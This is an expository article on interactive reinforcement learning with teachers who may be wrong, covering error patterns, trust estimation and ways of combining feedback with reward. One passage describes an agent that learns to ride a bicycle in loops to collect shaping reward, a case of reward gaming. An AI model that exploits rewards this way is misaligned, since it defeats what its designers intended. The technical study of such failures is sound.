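# Learning from unreliable human feedback in reinforcement learning: how agents estimate trust in a teacher, and when this fails

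## A reward function and a teacher who may be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, observes the result, and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Interactive reinforcement learning adds a teacher, usually a person but sometimes a sensor or another program, that gives feedback on the agent's behaviour during training. A good teacher can shorten training considerably, but teachers make mistakes, and an agent that follows all their feedback learns the mistakes too.

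Researchers have wanted to instruct machines rather than program them since the 1950s. In *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) trace this idea to Alan Turing and to John McCarthy's 1959 "Advice Taker". They also describe a framework from the early 1980s that divided advice-taking into five steps, from requesting advice to judging its value. They note that later systems often combine judging the advice with applying it. Judging advice separately is difficult because an agent that does not yet know the task cannot easily tell whether the teacher does.

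### The learning problem on a sixteen-cell table

*Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020) describes a robot arm that learns to pick up a cup from a table divided into a 4-by-4 grid. Suppose the cup is in the top right cell and the gripper starts above the bottom left one.

The *state* is the cell the gripper is over, so there are sixteen states. The five *actions* are moving one cell in any of the four directions and reaching down to grasp. The *reward* is +100 for a successful grasp, −10 for a failed grasp or for using up the sixteen actions allowed, and −1 otherwise. One attempt is an *episode*, and its total reward is its *return*. The shortest successful episode, six moves and a grasp, has a return of 94. A failed grasp on the first step gives a return of −10, and moving around until the actions run out gives −25. A *policy*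 assigns a probability to each action in each state, and the agent's aim is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run. The states, actions and rewards, together with the transition probabilities (which cell follows from which action) and a discount factor γ that makes distant rewards count for less than near ones, form a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard formal description of such a task.

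Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan described in 1992, is the algorithm underneath many of the methods in this field. It keeps a table with one number for each state and action. That number, the *Q-value* Q(s, a), estimates the long-term reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the agent adjusts one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

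The term in brackets is the difference between a new estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action) and the old one. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the agent adds to the old estimate. When choosing an action, the agent favours those with high Q-values but sometimes tries others. A common rule gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$, where a higher temperature τ makes the agent experiment more.

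Kessler Faulkner and colleagues used α = 1 and γ = 0.9 on the robot. Every Q-value starts at zero. The first successful grasp raises the value of grasping above the cup to 100. The next time the gripper enters that cell, the move that took it there gets −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89. On the following pass, the move before that one gets 79.1. The reward's effect moves back one cell per episode, so the agent has to follow the same route seven times before the value of its first move (about 48.5) reflects the reward for grasping the cup.

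That also assumes the agent has already succeeded once. An agent that starts in the opposite corner and picks among the five actions at random grasps the cup in roughly one episode in 240, if moves off the edge leave the gripper where it is. The robot experiment ran for only 40 episodes. Q-learning does better than random choice because it records failed grasps, but until the first success it receives the same reward of −1 for moving towards the cup as for moving away from it.

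Rewards like this are *sparse*, meaning they are informative only at a few states. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as its example of how hard sparse rewards make exploration. Designers still choose them because it is much easier to define success than to put a sensible number on every intermediate step. A teacher can give feedback on those intermediate steps. If the teacher says "right" whenever the gripper moves closer to the cup, the agent has something to learn from on the very first step.

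Grid worlds are convenient for experiments, but results from them may not hold in other environments. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of turning human feedback into extra reward, which worked for all kinds of users in a grid world but was ineffective in the platform game Infinite Mario, even with expert users.

### Feedback, advice and preferences

*Evaluative feedback* is a "right" or "wrong" label on an action the agent has just taken. The gripper moves up, and the teacher says "right". *Action advice* comes before the action: "move up". A *preference* is a choice between two stretches of behaviour, so the teacher watches the gripper follow two paths and picks the better one. (Najar and Chetouani class preferences as a kind of evaluative feedback; the difference in what the teacher looks at is large enough to justify a separate name.)

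These inputs carry different amounts of information. Advice identifies one of the five actions, whereas the label "wrong" rules out only one. Preferences require less feedback because one choice covers many actions. Zhang and colleagues cite work from 2017 in which people commented on as little as 1% of what the agent did. However, a person who makes one wrong choice misjudges a whole stretch of actions.

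When the teacher is unreliable, it also matters whether the agent can check the teacher's input before using it. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues prefer feedback to advice because, they argue, a robot would follow wrong advice the first time it came up, but can compare a feedback label with the reward before using it. This argument is weaker for an agent that can ignore advice, though that agent still needs some basis for ignoring it.

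Preferences are best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the agent typically has no reward except the one it infers from the teacher's choices. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with their own setting, in which the environment supplies a reward and human feedback supplements it. An agent with both sources can at least notice when they disagree.

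### The Imperfect Feedback MDP

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues gave this two-source problem a formal shape, the Imperfect Feedback MDP. It is the tuple (S, A, T, R, F\*, F, γ). The states S, actions A, transition probabilities T, reward function R and discount factor γ are those of an ordinary MDP. F\*(s, a) is the *correct feedback*, the feedback that would lead an agent to the best policy for R. F(s, a) is the *given feedback*, which is what the agent actually receives. A *corruption function* Γ connects them:

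$$F(s,a) = \Gamma(F^*(s,a))$$

The device comes from Everitt and colleagues, who had used it in 2017 for rewards that are themselves corrupt.

In the cup task, F\* is easy to write down. It is "right" for every move that brings the gripper closer and for a grasp above the cup, and "wrong" for everything else. This is a dense version of the sparse reward, with a usable label in every cell. An agent that knew Γ could undo the teacher's errors, but nobody can measure Γ without knowing F\*. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues point out that by the time the agent has learned enough to work out F\*, it no longer needs to correct the teacher.

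When there are only two labels, Γ can either keep a label or flip it, so describing a teacher's errors means describing when the flips happen. As written, Γ takes only the label as input, but in the paper's own examples it must also depend on the state and action, and describing other errors requires randomness or dependence on time.

The framework also assumes that R is correct. If the reward could also be wrong (corrupted reward is a problem in its own right), the agent could not tell from a disagreement between the reward and the teacher which to trust.

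### Five patterns of error

The simplest teacher errs at random. Each label is right with probability C, the teacher's *consistency*, regardless of the cell or the move. At C = 1 every label is right, and at C = 0.5 the labels are coin tosses. At C = 0.75, one label in four is a *random flip*. If the errors are independent, repeated labels reduce their effect, and the majority of five labels on the same move is right about 90% of the time. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, builds the same error into its simulated teachers by reversing a preference with probability ε.

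Collecting more labels does not correct *state-dependent errors*. The teacher in the robot experiment was an object detector with a camera, and the arm sometimes came between the camera and the cup. In initial tests, the gripper hid the cup completely in four of the sixteen cells (25% of the states) and partly in another two. When the cup was hidden, the detector could label a move "wrong" even if it brought the gripper closer to the cup. People make state-dependent errors too. A teacher who does not understand an arm's joint limits will approve moves that the arm cannot safely make, but judge well elsewhere. If a teacher mislabels every move in four of the sixteen cells and none in the other twelve, C is again 0.75 averaged over the grid, but every label in those four cells is wrong, no matter how many the agent collects.

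The hidden cup makes the teacher label good moves "wrong" but never bad moves "right", and a single C cannot express errors that go in only one direction. The distinction between the two kinds of error matters more now that the teacher may be a program that checks an agent's work. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) cites 2025 work by Cai and colleagues that models such a verifier's false positives and false negatives separately.

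A teacher may also have the wrong idea about the task and apply it consistently. Suppose she believes the cup is in the top left cell when it is in the top right. If we ignore moves into the table's edge, her labels are correct for every move up or down and wrong for every move left or right, so exactly half are wrong. An agent that described her only by C = 0.5 would ignore all her labels, even though it could use the up and down labels as given and reverse the left and right ones. There is no sharp line between these *consistent mistakes* and state-dependent errors, but consistent mistakes together lead the gripper to a specific wrong place, and checking whether the teacher agrees with herself will not expose them. B-Pref includes a similar case, a myopic teacher who gives too much weight to the end of each clip.

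In *systematic inversion*, the extreme case, a teacher calls every good move "wrong" and every bad move "right", either because they have mixed up the two buttons or because they mean harm. C is then 0, and no teacher does more damage to an agent that takes labels at face value. But an agent that knew the labels were inverted could flip them all and learn as fast as from a perfect teacher. Similarly, an agent that knew C was 0.1 could flip the labels and learn exactly as fast as with C = 0.9.

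Finally, *quality can change over time*. Changing indoor light added to the noise in the robot's detector. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, note that a human adviser's knowledge may change while watching the agent, and that adviser and agent may drift towards different goals. A teacher who guesses for the first 20 episodes and makes no mistakes in the last 20 also averages C = 0.75, so an agent that relies on the average will trust the early labels too much and the late ones too little. *Learning to Trust Experience* (2026) studies a related case in which the reward itself may be unreliable. Its learner's trust fell while early rewards were misleading and recovered once reliable ones returned.

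### Entry point, weight and reference signal

Anyone designing a method for learning from a teacher who may be wrong must decide where the learner uses the feedback, how much weight to give it, and what the agent judges the teacher against.

Najar and Chetouani list four ways an agent can use feedback. It can add the feedback to the reward, use it to adjust its Q-values, change the probabilities of actions directly (*policy shaping*), or let it override a single decision. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) still uses this scheme to classify its own method. The choice among the four affects how long the effect of an error lasts. Feedback that alters the reward or the Q-values can change which policy the agent ends up treating as best, so Kessler Faulkner and colleagues chose methods that change neither.

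The weight given to feedback can determine whether a teacher helps the agent. Bignold and colleagues tested a Q-learning agent on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A simulated teacher added +1 or −1 to the reward after each action. The task's own reward was −1 per step, so the teacher's feedback and the environment's reward were equal in size. They varied the teacher's accuracy in steps of 20 percentage points and ran each setting 100 times. Accurate teachers helped greatly. The largest drop in performance came at 40% accuracy, the first level at which most labels were wrong, and the agent could not recover because it could not distinguish the teacher's feedback from the environment's reward. The teacher was a rule with random errors, so the result provides little evidence about the other four patterns.

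To discount a bad teacher, the agent needs a *reference signal* to compare the teacher's feedback with. It may use returns, as Kessler Faulkner and colleagues do in their REPaIR algorithm, or its own Q-values, or other teachers. Each has a weakness. A return is available only when the episode ends, and it combines the effects of good and bad moves. Q-values are least accurate at the start, when the teacher could help most, and several teachers can share one mistake. An agent with no reward to check against may even be unable to tell honest teachers from those whose feedback is reversed. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) has to deal with this ambiguity because it learns a reward function together with a trust value for each source of preferences, and reversing the reward and all the trust values at once explains the same choices equally well.

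*Trust* is any number that sets how much weight an agent gives a teacher's feedback. It may be an estimate of the teacher's consistency, written Ĉ because it can differ from the true C, or simply a multiplier. With *fixed trust*, the designer chooses the number before training. Trust that shrinks on a preset schedule also counts as fixed, because the teacher's behavior can't change the schedule. With *learned trust*, the agent revises the number during training from evidence about the teacher. If the number can go below zero (*signed trust*), the agent inverts the feedback of a teacher it has found to be reliably wrong. Fixed trust needs no reference signal, but somebody has to know the teacher's quality in advance, which Erskine and colleagues consider unrealistic in many practical applications. Learned trust doesn't require that knowledge, but the agent's estimate of the teacher's reliability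 then depends on the quality of the reference signal.

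## How real teachers depart from the simple error model

Most methods that estimate trust numerically assume that teachers err only by flipping labels at random, with each error independent of the others. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) used this assumption in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, but added in a footnote that a person who has misjudged an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. If so, repeated labels correct fewer errors than they would if the errors were independent.

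The assumption would do little harm if pressing the wrong button were the only problem. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) had people train a cartoon dog to run towards a rat that appeared at one of the four edges of the screen. The correct action is obvious, so a wrong label is usually a slip. They estimated an average error rate of 8.5% among volunteers and 3.4% in one group of paid online workers, which makes C about 0.92 and 0.97. But these figures cover only the labels people chose to give, on a task with an indisputable correct action. Without those two conditions, C is much harder to estimate.

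### People against a perfect answer key

Cederborg and colleagues tested whether policy shaping, previously studied with a simulated teacher, would work with people. They recruited 26 volunteers on a university campus. Each volunteer played Pac-Man for five minutes, labelled a practice video, and then labelled two five-minute videos of games the experimenters had played, using one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". Everybody saw the same moves, so differences between sets of labels could not come from differences in the agent's behaviour.

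A Q-learning agent then played 1,000 games using each person's labels to adjust its action probabilities, with Ĉ fixed at 0.7 for everyone. For comparison, the experimenters built an *oracle*, a simulated teacher whose policy always won. The oracle labelled a move "right" if its policy would have made the same move and "wrong" if not, and it gave no label in situations it had not met in its own training. The scores are average rewards over the 1,000 games, with 500 points for a win.

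| Source of labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people did better than the oracle, apparently because the oracle was limited to one winning strategy and labelled moves from others "wrong", whereas people approved of several good strategies. The oracle's missing labels may also explain part of the gap. Grading these people against the oracle's policy would have counted each approved alternative as an error and made Ĉ too low, even though their labels were more useful than the oracle's.

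The study shows that people's labels helped an agent that assumed C = 0.7, but it did not measure C. The labels could have helped even if people's errors were far from independent.

### What silence means

The volunteers gave no label about 30% of the time. After the first round, the experimenters told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake (the approval group), and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better (the disapproval group). Both groups then labelled the same videos again, mirrored so that they looked new. On board 3, labels from the approval group led to a score of 371, against 410 for the disapproval group. One plausible reason is that the experimenters had asked the approval group to press "correct" only when sure that a move was the best one, which would have left many decent moves unlabelled. Each group had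 only 13 people, and the published confidence intervals are calculated as if each person's 30 learning runs were separate samples, so they understate how much the scores might differ with another 13 people.

The agent did better when it read silence as approval, even with teachers who had been told the opposite. This is evidence against the conclusion in Zhang and colleagues' survey that an agent has to adjust its reading of silence to the instructions, but it does not prove that people generally mean silence as approval. Cederborg and colleagues also tried labelling every move in the videos "good" and then every move "bad", and "good" worked significantly better because the recorded play was better than random. They accept that this explains part of the advantage of reading silence as approval.

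Loftin and colleagues found many teachers for whom silence meant disapproval. In 125 of 227 training sessions from their two volunteer studies, the teacher usually rewarded correct actions and usually gave no feedback on wrong ones. In 93 the teacher usually gave feedback on both, in 6 mainly on wrong actions, and in 3 on neither. The researchers had recruited some volunteers from dog-training groups, where withholding a treat is a normal way to say no. In three later studies with paid online workers, teachers gave feedback on both kinds of action in about 86% of sessions.

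Their model separates how well a teacher judges from how often the teacher speaks. The teacher misjudges an action with probability ε. The teacher then stays silent with probability μ⁺ after judging the action to be correct, or μ⁻ after judging it to be wrong. Suppose ε = 0.1, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9, so the teacher judges well and mostly gives praise. After a correct action, this teacher says "right" 81% of the time, "wrong" 1% of the time, and nothing otherwise. After a wrong action, the teacher says "right" 9% of the time and "wrong" 9% of the time, so half of the few labels given to wrong actions are mistaken.

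The share of correct labels then depends on how good the agent is and how it reads silence, although the teacher's judgement is 90% accurate throughout:

| How the agent treats silence | Agent is right 25% of the time | Agent is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.794 | 0.976 |
| Reads it as approval | 0.315 | 0.900 |
| Reads it as disapproval | 0.885 | 0.820 |

An agent that ignores silence would infer that the teacher had improved during training. An agent that treats silence as approval would start with a trust estimate so far below 0.5 that, if it uses signed trust, it might invert a good teacher's labels.

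Loftin and colleagues' algorithm I-SABL infers the silence rates during training while keeping ε fixed. In a study where 26 people completed at least one session, it reached a fully correct policy in significantly fewer steps than a version that ignored silence. I-SABL assumes a teacher's habits stay the same, but in about 15% of sessions in the first volunteer study, those habits changed between the first half and the second.

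### Praise for doing better than before

The simple error model treats an action as either right or wrong, whoever performs it. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people judge actions this way. Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell quickly without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog avoided it but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. The experimenters told each participant which kind of dog they had and showed examples. After every step, the participant gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to +50 (praise).

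The experimenters scripted the dog to act according to its type (bad, alright or good) for two episodes, then take the "alright" route in the third. They compared the feedback people gave on the first step of the third episode, a step that was the same in every condition. The average was +9.8 for dogs that had been bad, −18.3 for those that had been alright and −10.8 for those that had been good. Only the "bad" condition differed reliably from the others. Individual responses varied widely (the standard deviations were all above 20), and the paper gives no participant count, but the sign of the average changed with the dog's past behaviour.

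MacGlashan and colleagues call this *policy-dependent feedback* and model it with the *advantage function*:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here Qπ(s, a) is the long-term reward from taking action a and then following the agent's current policy π, and Vπ(s) is the average of those values over the actions the policy would choose. Suppose three actions are worth 2, 6 and 10. While the agent nearly always takes the worst one, V is about 2 and the middle action has an advantage of +4, so the teacher praises it. Once the agent has switched to the middle action, its advantage is 0 and the praise stops. If the agent then learns the best action and slips back to the middle one, the advantage is −4 and the teacher scolds it.

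The teacher has been sensible throughout, but the agent's records show "right" labels for an action in one state, then silence, then "wrong" labels for the same action in the same state. Under the simple model, a teacher who guesses would produce an even mixture of "right" and "wrong", so an estimate of C based on whether the teacher's labels agree moves towards 0.5. If the agent instead compares labels with the best policy, it counts each "right" label for this action as an error. Ĉ is then too low early in training, when teachers have most reason to praise partial improvements.

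Their algorithm COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses the feedback f directly as the advantage. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers that define the policy, each piece of feedback changes them by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

In COACH, positive feedback makes the action more probable and silence (f = 0) changes nothing, so a teacher can stop praising a learned action without undoing it. Knox and Stone's earlier method, TAMER (2009), learns to predict the feedback for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving it many rapid rewards. When they later rewarded it once for staying still, it drove forward, because one small reward had lowered its prediction for staying. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in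 under two minutes each, though the only trainer was a member of the research team.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can perform sub-optimally even when the feedback is an advantage, and proposed an episodic variant that they proved converges. COACH also has no term for the teacher's reliability, so it gives a mistaken label full weight and moves the policy the wrong way. To estimate C for a policy-dependent teacher, an agent would have to compare each label with the policy it was following at the time, and the teacher can only guess at that policy from the agent's actions.

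Recent work supports the idea that teachers judge progress. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of two robots early, midway and late in training and asked how they would help the robot. Participants judged the robot against the task in some of their 204 written answers and against its own earlier behaviour in others. Some chose to hold back so that the robot could learn independently, so silence can mean something other than approval or disapproval. Nobody taught a live robot and the analysis was qualitative, so the study cannot show how common these habits are or how much they would change Ĉ.

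### Too much praise, and feedback that fades

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake by sending it positive or negative rewards. On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was behaving correctly, so the robot's improvement does not fully explain the bias. Several said they believed it would learn better from positive feedback. People may also have stopped giving negative rewards because Sophie did not visibly react to them.

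A bias towards praise lowers Ĉ when the agent performs badly and raises it when the agent performs well. Suppose a teacher pays no attention and says "right" 70% of the time. If the agent is right 25% of the time, 40% of the labels are correct. If it is right 90% of the time, 66% are correct, and the teacher looks moderately reliable despite providing no information. Giving people a separate way to encourage the agent can help. Cederborg and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which Thomaz and Breazeal added a button for motivation, and people then used the evaluation channel less for encouragement.

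Evidence that people give less feedback over time is more mixed. Loftin and colleagues cite work by Knox, Stone and others in which feedback declined but could increase when the learner made mistakes. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that either fatigue or policy-dependent feedback could explain a decline. Thomaz and colleagues expected a decline, but their participants gave increasingly more rewards per action over the first three quarters of training, apparently because they had realised that the feedback was working.

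If all kinds of feedback become less frequent at the same rate, the share of correct labels does not change, but Ĉ increasingly relies on old evidence. If praise becomes less frequent and criticism continues, Ĉ falls. Suppose the earlier teacher, whose judgement is 90% accurate, now stays silent after 90% of the actions judged correct and 10% of those judged wrong. If the agent is right 90% of the time, only about 66% of the labels are correct. The agent makes few real mistakes to criticise, so the teacher's misjudgements make up a large part of the remaining feedback.

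### Labels attached to the wrong action

People also need time to react. MacGlashan and colleagues cite Knox's finding that feedback typically arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event it refers to. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it could make 6 to 24 more decisions before the feedback arrived. COACH therefore assigns feedback to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues used six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) reports that a delay of just over one second worked for its task and trainers. Cederborg and colleagues avoided most of the problem by making Pac-Man stand still after each move.

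A late label is harmless if the agent is still doing the same thing. But if the agent has moved on to something unrelated, and right and wrong actions are equally common, the label is correct only half the time. With a true C of 0.9 and 30% of labels misplaced in this way, the measured value is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. Delay therefore moves Ĉ towards 0.5, and the errors cluster when the agent changes what it is doing.

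Labels can also come too early. Sophie's teachers could attach a reward to a particular object, and 15 of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. They seem to have been telling her what to pick up next, although the instructions described the rewards as feedback. Correcting for reaction time would make this worse, because it would move the label even further from the action the teacher meant.

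## Ways of combining feedback with reward

How much a mistaken label harms learning depends on how the agent uses it. *Reward shaping* adds the feedback to the reward. *Action biasing* adds it to the Q-values, but only when the agent chooses an action. In *control sharing*, the agent follows the teacher's choice with some probability and its own choice otherwise. In the best-known version of *policy shaping*, the agent multiplies action probabilities based on rewards by action probabilities based on feedback.

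### The path of one wrong label

Suppose the agent in the cup task has already learned the correct Q-values, and the gripper is one cell to the left of the cup. Moving right is worth 89. Pushing against the edge of the table is the next best action, worth 79.1, because it wastes a step but leaves the gripper where it is. Moving down is worth 70.2, because the cup is then two moves away. Now the teacher labels moving right as "wrong", perhaps because the arm is hiding the cup from the camera.

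*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) describes the first three methods using the same two quantities. H(s, a) is the feedback on action a in state s, recorded as +r_h for "right" and −r_h for "wrong". B(s, a) is the influence the agent gives that feedback. In this example, r_h is 20 and B starts at 1.

In reward shaping, the agent learns from an altered reward:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + B(s,a)\,H(s,a)$$

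Moving right is now worth −1 − 20 + 0.9 × 100 = 69, slightly less than moving down. If the penalty stays, the best policy under the altered reward takes a three-move detour to a cup one move away, and more training only reinforces the detour. The error also spreads to cells that the teacher never mislabelled. One cell further left, the optimal value falls from 79.1 to 62.2.

Action biasing leaves the reward and the stored Q-values alone:

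$$a = \arg\max_a\,[\,Q(s,a) + B(s,a)\,H(s,a)\,]$$

Moving right also scores 69 here, but pushing against the edge still scores 79.1, so the gripper keeps pushing against the edge. In the short run this is worse than the detour. However, the stored value of moving right is still 89, so the gripper moves right again once B falls below about 0.5, when the penalty becomes smaller than the 9.9 gap between the two actions.

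In control sharing, the agent picks the action with the best feedback with probability

$$P(a = \arg\max_a H(s,a)) = \min(B(s,a),\,1)$$

and otherwise chooses as it would have done without a teacher. The size of r_h makes no difference, because only the ranking counts. One "wrong" label puts the move right below the four actions that have no labels at all. At B = 1 the agent will therefore take one of those four, which include grasping at an empty part of the table.

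Policy shaping, as Griffith and colleagues define it, multiplies two probabilities for each action and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$\pi(s,a) \propto \pi_R(s,a) \times \pi_F(s,a)$$

Here π_R is the probability that the action is the best one, judging by rewards, and π_F is the same probability judging by labels. The Advise algorithm calculates π_F from the number of "right" and "wrong" labels and the estimated consistency Ĉ. Suppose there are only two actions and the agent is still unsure, so π_R is 0.6 for the good action and 0.4 for the bad one. With Ĉ = 0.8, a single "wrong" label on the good action gives it a π_F of 0.2, and the agent then chooses it 27% of the time. Once experience has raised π_R to 0.99, the agent chooses it 96% of the time despite the label. Policy shaping is still in use, for example in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain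 Human Guidance*, where it steers an agent's exploration.

An agent can recover from errors in feedback that affect only its choice of actions, because it still learns its Q-values from the task's own reward. But the feedback's influence has to fade, or the evidence from rewards has to become strong enough to outweigh it. If the feedback adds a large and permanent bias, the agent would keep choosing an action that it had correctly learned was worse. The agent also has to try the mislabelled action occasionally, since it cannot learn the value of an action it never takes.

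In policy shaping, old labels keep their full weight, so repeated errors make both conditions harder to meet. Later labels outweigh random mistakes, but if the arm hides the cup every time the gripper is in that cell, the mistakes accumulate. After five "wrong" labels in the two-action example, the agent has only a 9% chance of choosing the good action, even with a π_R of 0.99. An agent that reached this point early would have had few opportunities to raise π_R.

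### Why extra reward can lead to loops

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm gave an agent extra reward for riding a bicycle towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the extra reward each time round.

Such loops can form even when every label is correct. Suppose a teacher praises good moves and stays silent about bad ones, as many of Loftin and colleagues' volunteers did, and each "right" adds 50 to the reward. With γ = 0.9, a gripper one cell from the cup earns a discounted total of 184, including the praise, by moving over the cup and grasping it. If it instead moves away for a reward of −1, comes back for a reward of 49, and repeats this with no limit on the number of steps, it earns about 227. The loop beats grasping the cup once a "right" adds more than about 35, or more than about 12 if the teacher also mistakenly praises the move away.

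Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add rewards without changing which policy is best. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, restates their rule. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and a move from s to s′ adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Moving from a cell with a potential of 20 to one with a potential of 30 earns 0.9 × 30 − 20 = 7, and moving back costs 12, so nothing is gained by going back and forth. In general, if we add up the discounted extra rewards along a path, the potentials of the states in between cancel:

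$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

As the path gets longer, the first term shrinks towards zero and the total approaches −Φ(s₀), whichever route the agent takes. The extra reward therefore cannot make one policy better than another. (In tasks that end, this also requires a potential of zero at the end.)

A teacher's labels rarely fit this form, which requires praise for moving towards the cup to have an exactly corresponding penalty for moving away. A single wrong or missing label can break this correspondence. Griffith and colleagues make the same objection to treating infrequent or inconsistent feedback as a shaping reward.

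Wiewiora also proved that, given the same experiences, a Q-learning agent that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that instead starts with Φ(s) added to its Q-values. With the usual rules for choosing actions, the two agents also behave identically. A badly chosen potential is therefore a bad initial guess, which experience can correct, though perhaps slowly. Wiewiora notes that if the starting values are too low, the time an agent needs to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task. The potential also adds the same amount to the value of every action in a state, so it cannot represent the judgement that one of those actions is wrong.

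The classical guarantee covers a fixed potential, but current systems often change their extra rewards during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of adaptive methods and treats the relationship between adaptation speed and the learner's stability as unresolved. This is a concern for learned trust because an agent that adds a teacher's feedback to the reward, and keeps revising how much weight to give it, is learning from a changing reward.

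### TAMER+RL and feedback from people

TAMER, which acts on its predictions of a person's feedback, originally didn't use a task reward. Knox and Stone (2010) added one in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* and called the result TAMER+RL. They regarded human feedback as rich in information but flawed, and the task reward as poor in information but correct by definition. A person first trained a TAMER agent. The researchers then froze the agent's model of that person's feedback and used it to guide SARSA(λ), a close relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action it takes next.

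Knox and Stone tried eight ways of combining feedback with reward on Mountain Car, with at least 30 runs of 500 episodes for each. They used two feedback models, one from a fairly typical trainer and one from the best of 19. Action biasing collected the most reward with both models, followed by control sharing, and reward shaping also improved on SARSA(λ) alone. In all three methods, the weight on the feedback shrank by 2% after every episode, which halves it about every 34 episodes. Knox and Stone required human influence to recede in this way so that the same policies would remain optimal. The three methods that changed the learner's initial Q-values, its inputs or its set of actions were among the four worst.

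Of the eight methods Knox and Stone tested, their attempt at potential-based shaping had the least effect. It set each state's potential to the highest feedback that the model predicted for any action in that state. Knox and Stone suggest that people's feedback is mostly about which action is better in a given state, and contains little information about which states are better.

Good feedback could also make good actions look worse than bad ones when Q-values started too high. Designers often start them that way so that an agent will try every action. When the agent follows the teacher, the values of the recommended actions fall towards their true level, while the actions the teacher would have avoided keep their inflated values. SARSA(λ) alone did best with high starting values, but nearly all the combined methods did better with low ones.

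Two years later, Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, retested the four most successful methods and introduced the names "action biasing" and "control sharing". The fourth method, Q augmentation, adds feedback to the Q-values during learning as well as during action choice. They added a second task, cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Action biasing and control sharing beat both SARSA(λ) alone and the feedback model alone on both tasks, and were the least sensitive to the choice of weight. On cart pole, reward shaping made no significant difference even at the best weight tested. Q augmentation performed better than reward shaping but worse than the other two methods. From this ranking, Knox and Stone concluded that feedback works better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more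 it alters what the agent learns from each step.

That conclusion comes from experiments with competent trainers. One of the researchers gave the feedback for cart pole, and neither study varied how often the trainer was wrong.

In the 2012 paper, a person could also start teaching while reinforcement learning was already under way. A fixed schedule for the weight on feedback would not work, because the weight has to rise when the teacher steps in. The agent therefore tracked, as a value between 0 and 1, how recently the person had taught it in each region of the task. The weight was high in states similar to those the teacher had just commented on, and declined when the teaching stopped. Agents with this addition did better than SARSA(λ) alone in all the conditions tested, although three training runs per condition were too few for statistical significance.

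This weight reflects how recently the teacher gave feedback, so a bad teacher who comments often will have a lot of influence. Knox and Stone mention an alternative by Sridharan, who increased the weight when the feedback model and the agent's own Q-values would lead to the same actions. This is an early form of learned trust, in which the agent judges the teacher's feedback against its own Q-values.

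### Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher

Griffith and colleagues varied the teacher's accuracy. Their Pac-Man had to eat two pellets on a 5-by-5 grid while avoiding a ghost, and their Frogger had to cross a 4-by-4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. In both games, the agent received 500 points for winning, −500 for losing and −1 for each step. Pac-Man also earned 10 points for each pellet.

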